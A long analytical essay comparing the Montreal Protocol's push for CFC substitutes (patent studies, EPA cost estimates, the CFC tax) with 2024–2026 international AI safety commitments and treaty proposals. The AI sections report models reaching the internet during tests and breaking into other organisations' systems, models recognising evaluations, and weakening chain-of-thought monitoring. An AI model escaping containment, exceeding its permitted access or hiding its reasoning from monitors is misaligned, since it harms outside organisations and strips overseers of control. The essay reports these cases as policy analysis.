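The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues nearly the opposite, that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so an agreement was largely in their interest. Dugoua groups him and the economist Geoffrey Heal with writers who think that industry already had substitutes, or had made a breakthrough, by the time governments negotiated. *The New York Times* wrote in 2002 that substitutes had been "readily available". The sociologist Reiner Grundmann, by contrast, called the idea that industry already had substitutes "the most pervasive and most widespread myth surrounding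 the Montreal Protocol". Benedick traced the myth to ill feeling between Americans and Europeans over the Concorde airliner, and it resembles the European producers' suspicion in 1986 that DuPont had a secret substitute.

Scott Barrett, an economist, makes an argument that does not depend on what DuPont had in its laboratories. In his 1994 theory of environmental treaties, each country pays for its own cuts but every country shares the benefit. Suppose that ten countries share the ozone layer and that each tonne cut is worth $3 to every one of them. If cutting a tonne costs $2, each country will do it without a treaty. If it costs $10, the ten countries together would gain $30, but the one that pays would gain only $3, so each prefers to leave the job to the others. No world government can make them do it. Barrett concluded that large agreements hold together only when cuts are cheap, which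 is also when countries would have made most of them anyway. On this view, so many countries joined the Montreal Protocol because it asked for little. (Barrett later argued that the treaty's trade restrictions had solved the problem of enforcement, which gives the treaty more credit.)

EPA's analysis of the American rules supports Barrett's theory, at least for the United States. EPA estimated that limits like those agreed in 1987 would cost the country $21 billion by 2075 and bring benefits of $3,575 billion to Americans born before then. If the United States had adopted the limits alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, or 65 times the cost. Nearly all of the estimated benefit was from preventing deaths from skin cancer, with each life valued at $3 million. EPA also assumed that without controls CFC use would grow until 2050 and ozone would eventually fall by half. The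 estimates depend heavily on both assumptions, but even if these were far too high, the United States would still have had good reason to act alone.

However, the American government imposed no costly limit on CFCs between the aerosol ban of 1978 and the treaty. The EPA had not yet produced these figures, and low forecasts of ozone loss had made the problem look less urgent. Barrett's theory helps explain why the United States signed, but not how HFC-134a moved from the laboratory to factory production.

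Falkner thinks that companies' technical choices set the pace of the rules. Governments depended on industry to tell them what was feasible, and they tightened the schedule in 1990 and 1992 after companies had shown that they could go faster. If so, technology drove the treaty at least as much as the reverse. *Fixing the Climate* (2022), by the legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor, gives most of the credit to the treaty's committees. On these committees, engineers and officials took one industry at a time, tried out solutions and used the results to revise the deadlines and exemptions. One example is the halon committee's review of exemption requests in 1993.

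### Counting patents

Companies should have done most of their research before 1987 if the substitutes were ready by then, but afterwards if the treaty pushed them to develop substitutes. Dugoua tested this in a 2025 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* by counting patents and scientific articles.

She started with 14 HCFCs and HFCs that could replace CFCs. Twelve came from a December 1988 report by the producers' AFEAS programme, and two, both for foam, came from histories of the treaty. She then searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for the names of these molecules. HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names. The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles mentioning at least one of the molecules. She dated each patent by its application because the patent office may take years to grant one.

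Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde to check whether patents on substitutes had increased only because chemical companies were patenting more of everything. These pollutants have similar industrial uses but are unrelated to ozone depletion. She excluded three that companies had proposed as CFC substitutes, and any that appeared in more than ten times as many documents as the average substitute. From the rest, she kept the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to that of the substitutes. For patents, the comparison stops in 1992 because the EPA published its timetable for regulating these pollutants in 1993.

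Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the substitutes:

effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Before the treaty, an average of 5.4 patents a year mentioned each substitute. Between 1988 and 1992 that number rose by about 21 more than in the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 per cent. The gap became statistically significant in 1989 and kept growing. For articles, the increase was about 13 a year from a base of 2.2. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year to about 30.

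The figure of 21 is probably too high. Dugoua adjusted for differences in what the documents were about, using software that sorts their words into topics. A molecule has no topics in a year when no document mentions it, so the calculation omits those years. Including them and removing the adjustment lowers the estimate to 16.5 patents a year, or about 300 per cent. Nearly all of that drop comes from including the omitted years, since adjusting for topics makes almost no difference.

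This method also counts some patents more than once. Over a third of the patents mention at least two of the 14 molecules, so 3,270 patents become 5,999 observations. To avoid this, Dugoua treated the 14 molecules as one and counted each patent once. She compared the substitutes with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of pollutants whose patent counts had closely followed those of the substitutes up to 1985.

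| Method | Extra patents a year | Increase | Extra articles a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, for each molecule | 21 | almost 400% | 13 | 576% |
| Synthetic control, for all 14 together | 84 | 135% | 49 | 177% |

To check whether 84 patents a year could easily be due to chance, she repeated the calculation for each pollutant in the pool as if the treaty had covered it. Few showed as large an increase as the substitutes.

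The synthetic-control estimates are safer to use, and they still mean that patenting more than doubled. They are also consistent with research on other industries. A 1983 study predicted that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent. A 135 per cent increase in patents is therefore a rise of 0.14 to 0.27 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the expected price. The economist David Popp found that energy patents rose by 0.06 to 0.35 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in energy prices.

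### Did companies have patents in reserve?

Companies might have developed the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until a treaty made them worth selling. Dugoua argues that in that case they would have rushed to file patents once governments signed. Several companies were working on the same molecules, and each risked losing its invention to a rival that filed first.

She found no such rush. Monthly applications rose gradually over the two years after September 1987, and DuPont and Allied-Signal, the most active companies, filed most of their patents after 1989. But in the weeks after the signing, both applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably did have a head start on some of the technology.

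The test would miss manufacturing details that a producer kept as trade secrets, before and after the treaty, instead of patenting them. But the production figures also make a hidden breakthrough unlikely. If DuPont had solved the main problems by 1986, it probably would not still have been comparing ways to make HFC-134a in October 1988, and ICI probably would not have beaten it to the market.

Of the 566 companies that filed patents on these molecules after 1987, 87 per cent had never filed one before, though the rest still filed 57 per cent of the patents. Many of the later patents cover subjects that earlier ones rarely did, including lubricants. This fits the history of HFC-134a, which chemists had known for decades but which needed a new compressor oil.

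### Other causes of the increase

Dugoua concluded in the 2021 version of her paper that the "post-Montreal regime" had triggered almost all of the science and innovation on CFC substitutes. In the 2023 version, she dropped that sentence and wrote that the protocol led to the development of substitutes. The more cautious wording is better, because many other things happened in the same few years.

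Her estimate, she explains, covers the 1987 treaty together with the ratifications, the tighter limits of 1990 and 1992, and national laws such as the American Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. She compares this with a world in which countries took only limited action on their own. That may be the wrong comparison for the United States, where officials had argued for an 85 per cent cut before the treaty and DuPont expected strict national rules if talks failed. About 60 per cent of the patents belonged to American companies or inventors, and some of these would probably have done the same research under a purely American law.

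The ozone findings of March 1988 came only six months after the treaty, and DuPont announced its phase-out that month. To test whether public alarm explained the increase in patents, Dugoua examined six molecules that consumers would never encounter, such as those used in large industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of them also rose sharply. This counts against consumer alarm as the explanation, but public pressure also reached companies that sold no aerosols. One of the six molecules, HCFC-225cb, was a candidate for cleaning electronics, and the Natural Resources Defense Council had publicly named AT&T and IBM as large emitters in 1987.

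Companies had also restarted their research before the treaty. ICI did so in March 1986, and DuPont decided to revive its programme the same year. Popp found an average lag of 3.7 years between a change in energy prices and the patents that followed. If research on CFC substitutes had a similar lag, many of the patents of 1989 and 1990 would have come from decisions made in 1985 or 1986. Dugoua replies, correctly, that some inventions take only months, and patent counts kept rising into the 1990s. But the treaty's signature cannot explain the research that companies had already restarted.

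The choice of molecules may also add to the effect. Her main list dates from December 1988, after companies had dropped the candidates that failed early tests. A list from 1986 would have included some of those candidates and might have shown a smaller increase.

Finally, a patent does not show that a product was ready to sell. The most cited patent in her collection is for an asthma spray that uses HFC-134a, and new sprays of that kind still had to go through clinical trials. Producers reported making only 200 tonnes of HFC-134a in 1990, three years after the signing. The molecules she studied also do not cover terpenes, water-based cleaning and no-clean soldering, which replaced far more CFC-113 than any new fluorocarbon did.

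The evidence favours Benedick over Sunstein, but Benedick's account needs one large change. Producers developed substitutes mainly because they expected binding rules, and that expectation began to influence them while the treaty was still under negotiation. Sunstein is right that American producers had started working on substitutes before September 1987, but they did so because they expected limits on CFCs, as DuPont more or less said in 1986 when it blamed the lack of substitutes on a lack of incentives. They also had no replacement for CFC-12 ready to sell. The treaty strengthened the expectation of rules and extended it to DuPont's foreign competitors. Nobody can say with much confidence what American rules alone would have achieved.

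### A model of falling costs

Dugoua also tries to reconcile her results with Barrett's theory. She accepts that governments signed in 1987 because they expected the cost to be low, but someone still has to do the research before a cheap technology exists. She suggests that the modest first treaty made later cuts cheaper, so governments could then agree to a phase-out they would have refused in 1987.

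The 2021 version of Dugoua's study expresses this in a formula:

new cost = old cost × (1 − r)^q

Here the cost is the cost of cutting one more unit, q is the amount countries cut in the previous period, and r is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

Suppose the cost starts at 100, the learning rate is 2 per cent per unit cut, and governments will accept a complete phase-out only when the cost is below 70. They would reject it in the first period. If they cut 20 units in that period, the cost falls to 100 × 0.98²⁰, or about 67, and they would accept a complete phase-out in the second. If they cut only 10 units, the cost falls to about 82, and they would reject it again.

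In the model, learning also leads each country to cut more without a treaty, because cutting becomes cheaper. The next agreement therefore has less to add. This helps answer the claim that the easy later stages of the phase-out show the treaty was never needed.

The model fits the sequence of Montreal, London and Copenhagen well, but its mechanism fits some industries better than others. In the model, the cost depends on past cuts. Electronics companies did learn this way, by changing one production line and sharing the results. But DuPont announced its HFC-134a plant in September 1988, before the first limit on CFCs had taken effect, so it was responding to cuts it expected. The aerosol ban fits the model even less well. It was a large cut, but replacing the gas in deodorants didn't teach companies how to lubricate compressors, and Dugoua herself finds no sign that the ban stimulated research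 on these 14 molecules.

She also doesn't estimate the learning rate from data, so the formula illustrates her argument without testing it. A better model for cars and refrigerators would have companies invest according to how strict they expect the next limit to be and how likely they think governments are to enforce it. That would give more weight to the treaty's trade restrictions and review dates, and less to the size of the first cut. Dugoua also stresses the trade restrictions, which she thinks persuaded companies that the limits would hold.

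### What EPA expected the treaty to cost

EPA's August 1988 analysis quantified the risk that substitutes would arrive late. It assumed that HCFC-141b would go on sale in 1991, and HFC-134a and HCFC-123 in 1992. EPA then calculated what the 1987 limits would cost the United States both if CFC users were slow to adopt existing methods, such as recycling coolant at garages and cleaning electronics with terpenes or water, and if they were quick.

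| In 1985 dollars | Slow users | Quick users |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to 2000 | $2.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Cost to 2075 | $39.5 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Rise in the price of CFCs in 1989, per kilogram | $6.69 | none |
| Rise in 1998, per kilogram | $5.48 | $4.49 |
| Cost to 2000 if substitutes come two years late | $4.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Rise in 1993 if substitutes come two years late | $50.00 | $1.84 |

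The $50 is the highest increase the model allowed, which means EPA could find no way for slow users to make the 20 per cent cut of 1993 if the new chemicals were two years late. For quick users, the same delay would add only about $20 million to the cost by 2000. Whether the country could keep its promise therefore depended at least as much on how quickly garages, electronics factories and hospitals switched as on how soon DuPont's chemists had the substitutes ready.

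Five groups of users mattered most: car repairers, car air-conditioner makers, electronics and other solvent users, hospitals that sterilised equipment with CFC mixtures, and aerosol makers. EPA expected the cost to 2000 to be $1.3 billion if these five moved quickly and everyone else was slow, close to its estimate if all users moved quickly. One of EPA's assumptions, that cars would switch to a blend of CFC-12 and dimethyl ether, looks doubtful in hindsight. Solvent users alone would reduce the early price increases a good deal, because other users could buy the CFCs they gave up.

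In the event, HFC-134a was in production before EPA's date of 1992, and many users were quick as well.

### Why a late substitute could pay

EPA also found a reason why the companies developing the substitutes might prefer to go slowly. It planned to enforce the limits by giving each producer and importer a quota. As quotas shrank, CFCs would become scarce and their price would rise, although they would cost no more to make. Producers would keep the extra money customers paid, which EPA expected to total between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion by 2000. If users were slow to adapt, a one-year delay in the substitutes would add $2.7 billion to that total, and a two-year delay would add more than $10 billion.

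A producer that delayed alone would also risk losing the new market to a competitor, and the race between DuPont and ICI suggests that this risk worried them more. EPA still thought a fee on CFCs would usefully supplement the quotas, because the government would collect the extra money and producers would no longer have a reason to delay.

Congress did something similar in 1989, when it passed a tax on CFCs and halons. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a research and advocacy group, gives the rate for 1990 and 1991 as $1.37 a pound, about twice the price of the chemicals. The rate had more than tripled by 1996.

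The tax on each chemical depended on how much it damaged the ozone layer. The law, as reprinted in Tax Notes' *Sec. 4681 Imposition of tax*, multiplies a base rate by the chemical's ozone-depletion factor. CFC-12 has a factor of 1.0, so its tax in 1990 was the full base rate of $1.37 a pound, or about $3 a kilogram. The tax also applied to certain imported products, so that American manufacturers would not lose sales to foreign ones that used untaxed CFCs.

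Recycled chemicals were exempt from the tax, according to Tax Notes, so garages had another reason to recover coolant instead of venting it. Congress taxed halons and rigid foam insulation more lightly, probably because their users had the fewest alternatives. Those users paid no tax in 1990 and about 25 cents a pound for the next three years. At the full rate, the tax on halon-1301, which has an ozone-depletion factor of 10, would have been $13.70 a pound.

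The tax makes it harder to say what the treaty achieved, because the treaty did not require the tax. It raised American CFC prices from 1990, well before the treaty's cuts were due to begin. The increase in patents was already clear in 1989, so the tax cannot have started it, but the tax probably helped sustain it. The tax must also have encouraged users to switch to unpatented methods.

### Forecasts and outcomes

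The cost of the phase-out is harder to establish. A company that redesigned a refrigerator in 1993 might have done so anyway to save electricity, and some companies saved money by giving up CFCs. One way around this is to look at prices. A user keeps buying CFC-12 as long as it costs less than doing without it. So if CFC-12 sells for $8 a kilogram, the last user to give up a kilogram faced a cost of about $8, which economists call the marginal cost.

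*Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compared two sets of marginal cost forecasts with marginal costs derived from American market prices. The forecasts published in May 1986, before the treaty, were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and slightly too low for CFC-113. Those published in August 1988 appear to have been too low.

Hammitt's results show that the phase-out cost less than forecast for only two of the three main CFCs, and only against forecasts made before the treaty. They only partly support the common claim that CFCs prove regulation turns out cheaper than anyone predicts. The 1986 forecasters wrote before the race to produce HFC-134a, which probably explains some of their error. Two years later, analysts knew about the new chemicals and cleaning methods, and may have expected too much of them.

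The result for CFC-113 is consistent with the money Northern Telecom and others saved by giving it up, because the marginal cost is the cost to the last user, and the savings went to the first ones. A large electronics company could stop cleaning its boards and save money, while a small workshop or a gyroscope maker might still have needed a solvent and had to pay whatever it cost.

Cost forecasts for a complete phase-out were much higher than EPA's figures for the 1987 limits. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) estimated about $2 billion a year for the United States and $6.3 billion for the world, in 1990 dollars. EPA's estimate of $1.0 billion to $2.7 billion had covered the whole period to 2000. The two estimates use different methods, but the gap is far too wide for that to be the only reason. The gap fits what UNEP's economists expected in 1989,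 which was that the first half of the cuts would cost little and most of the expense would come in the second.

The highest forecast is in *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that opposed the phase-out. It estimated that the phase-out would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Per year, that is two to five times what the National Academies had estimated for all uses together.

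New cars can account for very little of such a sum. HFC-134a added about $5 to the cost of each car, or $75 million a year for 15 million vehicles. Most of the expense would have had to come from converting or replacing machines already in use, and recycled CFCs probably kept that cost well below the upper end of the institute's range.

### What replaced CFCs

Andersen and colleagues estimate that HFCs eventually took over only about 15 per cent of the old uses. The other 85 per cent went to not-in-kind technology such as pump sprays and no-clean soldering, to containment (using less of a chemical by stopping leaks and recycling it), or to doing without. The estimate depends on how one counts a use that has disappeared, and Andersen promoted these methods for many years, but it fits what happened in sprays and electronics.

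That figure is also far below the industry's 1989 forecast, which gave HCFCs and HFCs together 40 per cent of the market in 2000. Part of the gap reflects the different dates, because HCFCs were always going to be temporary. The rest arose because customers found they could manage without another fluorocarbon. At 15 per cent of the old volume, producers would have had to charge nearly seven times the price of CFCs to earn the same revenue (1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7).

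The patent evidence therefore covers the smaller part of the change. Dugoua's 14 molecules are HCFCs and HFCs, and no comparable study measures how far the treaty encouraged companies to repair leaks, redesign products or stop cleaning circuit boards. Recovering coolant at garages took little invention, and research on terpene cleaning had begun before the treaty. Most users lacked a strong enough reason to adopt either method until the treaty, the tax and the coming ban provided one.

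## International AI commitments that run ahead of safety methods

A coming ban gave CFC users a reason to fix leaks and redesign their factories. Governments and companies are now making promises about AI that also depend on unfinished technical work. They lack reliable safety methods, meaning techniques for making an AI system behave as intended or for showing that it does.

An AI commitment made before the necessary safety methods exist can set a deadline for a result. If the method isn't ready by then, the parties must break the commitment or give up the activity. A commitment can also halt an activity until someone shows that a safety method works. The parties can obey the halt without such a method, but they can't end it until they have one.

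None of the commitments and proposals in the table sets a year by which anyone must have a working safety method. (Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.)

| Commitment | Status | What it requires | For how long | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary | No model whose risks stay above a set threshold | No end date | Mostly the companies |
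| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Four layers of controls and audits | No end date | Company staff, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| US–China understandings, November 2026 | Partly spoken only | Guardrails and human control | No end date | Nobody named |
| Conditional AI safety treaty, 2025 | Proposal | Audits of large models, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Until the risk is acceptable | Government safety institutes |
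| Public call, October 2025 | Petition | A ban on superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named |
| Draft superintelligence agreement, November 2025 | Proposal | A ban on large training runs and some research | Until it is safe, possibly decades | A coalition led by the US and China |
| "Common limits", November 2026 | Proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist | No model beyond a set level | Until monitoring reaches a milestone | Not settled |

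### What safety methods can do in 2026

Companies and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder real task, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because a model can answer questions about biology without being able to guide a beginner through laboratory work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) takes this point from the researcher Luca Righetti, and adds that small changes to a test's wording can alter the result and that nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. The British government's AI institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe.

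Companies justify releasing AI models partly by pointing to an upper limit on the harm a model could do, based on tests the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that such tests are running out.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes more realistic tests in which beginners attempt a simulated version of an attack with and without a model's help. Suppose 10 of 100 succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it. The model has tripled the success rate, but someone still has to decide whether that increase is too much.

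Another method is to watch what a model does, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception, but the method is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that nothing else can yet fully replace this kind of monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects the main ways of auditing models to decline further and models to recognise more often that they are being tested.

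Companies have had trouble even keeping models inside their test environments. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have reported similar incidents. So safety methods catch many problems and can sometimes show that a weak model lacks a dangerous ability, but they can't yet show that a strong model will behave safely.

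### Seoul and the White House

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, explain how it would stay below them, and not develop or release a model if it could not do so. The only deadline was for publishing these plans, which were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Two months after that summit, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that "some developers" had published such plans.

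A company can keep a commitment to stop at a capability threshold only if it can tell when a model has crossed it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, has warned that capability tests are not on track to do what such commitments require. A company whose model passes every available test can treat the model as dangerous, build harder tests, or release it on a weaker argument for its safety. No outside body can overrule that choice, just as nobody outside DuPont could decide when the condition in its 1975 pledge had been met.

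By 2026 attention had moved to audits. On 29 September that year, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which had all signed in Seoul, signed an accord at the White House with the chip maker Nvidia. The accord says companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should make sure that the company fixes any problems they find. None of these four layers includes a level of risk at which a company must stop.

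The accord also calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, although three of the signatories had just reported that theirs had done so. It sets no date for achieving this and no penalty for failing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord leaves room for later laws. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the committee of directors may matter more than the internal team, because the team's warnings are useful only if someone with authority acts on them.

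An outside audit of one signatory shows how far the third layer can currently go. In October 2026 the evaluator METR, given a good deal of access, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the main finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable worry, but the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check the evidence themselves.

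Anthropic has since announced a plan that goes further. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's intention to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments with the most advanced AI companies have promised less, and much of what they have promised is not in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that the two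 countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

The most specific promise came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

An army can already keep a promise of human control over strikes by requiring an officer to approve each one. It is much harder for the other side to check, because a satellite can't show whether a person approved a decision or had time to think about it. A promise of human control over AI in general is broader, and it would depend on the monitoring methods that are now getting weaker.

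### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty on AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise this threshold. They or other public bodies would test each model above it at intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China joined.

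Parts of this could start soon. Other dangerous industries already have audits of security and management, and cloud companies could report how much computing each customer uses. Testing the models is harder, and the paper calls the choice of audit methods an open problem.

The proposal is also unclear about what happens when a test is inconclusive. One sentence says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The next says a pause follows if they determine that it does pose one, which puts the burden on the institute. The difference would hardly matter if the tests were good, but the tests of 2026 would probably be inconclusive for many advanced models. The treaty would then stop most of those models or almost none, depending on which sentence applied.

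Researchers disagree about whether the evidence should show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted an earlier treaty, want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as some other high-risk industries do. They concede that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, so regulators might have to settle for broader risk assessments.

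### A halt until superintelligence is safe

Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the October 2025 public call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. This puts the burden of proof entirely on those who want to go ahead. The call does not name anyone to judge whether scientists agree, and because it also requires public support, a technical solution alone would not end the ban.

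*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a ban on developing superintelligence might work. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

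The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a freely downloadable Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that many operations.

To enforce this, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory and inspect the buildings that house them. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs very roughly 1 to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them, running at half that speed, would need two to four years to reach the upper limit but only one or two weeks to reach the lower one. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore get around the approval rule fairly easily, but it would be slow to train a banned model.

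Most of the tools for keeping this promise exist, since inspectors can count chips without knowing how to make an AI system safe. Tamper-resistant devices that would show what a chip is doing still need development. The ban on certain research would be harder to enforce, because enforcement would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Nobody has a way to end the halt. The authors expect it might last decades, and they accept that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead. They also say governments do not yet have the political will for it.

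Their case depends on how likely a catastrophe is. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify halting development, and that regulators could not license superintelligence safely because they don't know how to align it either. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that researchers need more capable models to learn how to control them, would probably prefer a treaty that allows development to continue under inspection.

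### Why computing power is easy to count but hard to rely on

Both treaty proposals base their limits on computing power because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. The European Union's AI Act also applies extra rules above 10²⁵ operations, and an American order of 2023 required reports above 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed treaties mostly set lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. This 10,000-fold range suggests that little is known about where the danger starts.

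The larger problem is that developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. The American reporting threshold of 2023 would not have covered those models.

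In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to estimate gains in training efficiency by training small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or about 1.9 times a year.

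At that rate, a government would have to cut its limit almost in half every year to hold capability steady. After ten years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 2 × 10²¹, well below the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, so the rate for large models may be quite different. Still, the estimate helps explain why Miotti and Wasil want governments to review the limit at least once a year, and why others suggest every couple of months. It also explains why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. If Patel and Han are right that data is the larger source of progress, restricting only work on model design would miss it.

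### Limiting what a model can do

Another option is to limit a result of training. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using a model's skill at predicting text. Models learn this skill in the first stage of training, called pretraining. The model gives a probability *p* to each token, a word or piece of a word, and its error or "loss" is:

loss = −(average of ln *p* for the tokens that actually come next)

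Perplexity is e raised to the loss. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. Lower values of either mean better prediction.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measures, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Like Scher and colleagues, he wants a halt that lasts until a method works, but his would happen in steps and among companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has linked the idea to the White House accord, in which the companies agreed to develop shared standards.

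A loss limit would cover gains from better data and algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses, but not gains made after pretraining, when companies use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks that any system for pacing AI would have to compensate for its drawbacks as a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. A limit on loss alone would have missed almost all of the progress between them.

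Companies' loss figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.4, the one that treats the word as a single token has a loss of 1.4 per token, while the one that splits it into two has a loss of 0.7 per token. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but companies would also have to use the same test text. OpenAI took its text from its private code, which it may not want to share with competitors.

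Fast AI progress could leave little time to meet a milestone. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. Part of the change may be an artefact, since OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of text, but Anthropic's newly published curve also falls over time.

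Broad tests of ability come closer to what governments care about, and they reflect both stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests into one index and finds that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, around when companies turned to reinforcement learning. But a company learns a model's score only after training it, and a model that recognises a test may not show what it can do. A limit that applied only at release would also not cover models that a company has trained but not released. Anthropic's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released by early December, and the latest of them scored well above its best public model.

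## Where the ozone case fits AI and where it does not

All of these proposals depend on safety methods that nobody has yet. Some cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, usually to show that governments can agree to restrict a profitable technology, and it does show that. Few writers on AI have worked through the harder question of whether governments can also set limits first and expect a technical solution to follow.

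### What writers on AI have taken from the treaty

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that a single international laboratory do all research on advanced AI, while its member countries banned such work elsewhere. As a precedent, they cite the world's move from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology". That simplifies what happened. HFCs took over only about 15 per cent of CFCs' former uses, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase HFCs down. The proposal also has no equivalent of HFCs. The laboratory would try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safety research could be slow and that they have little evidence for the safer designs they hope to use.

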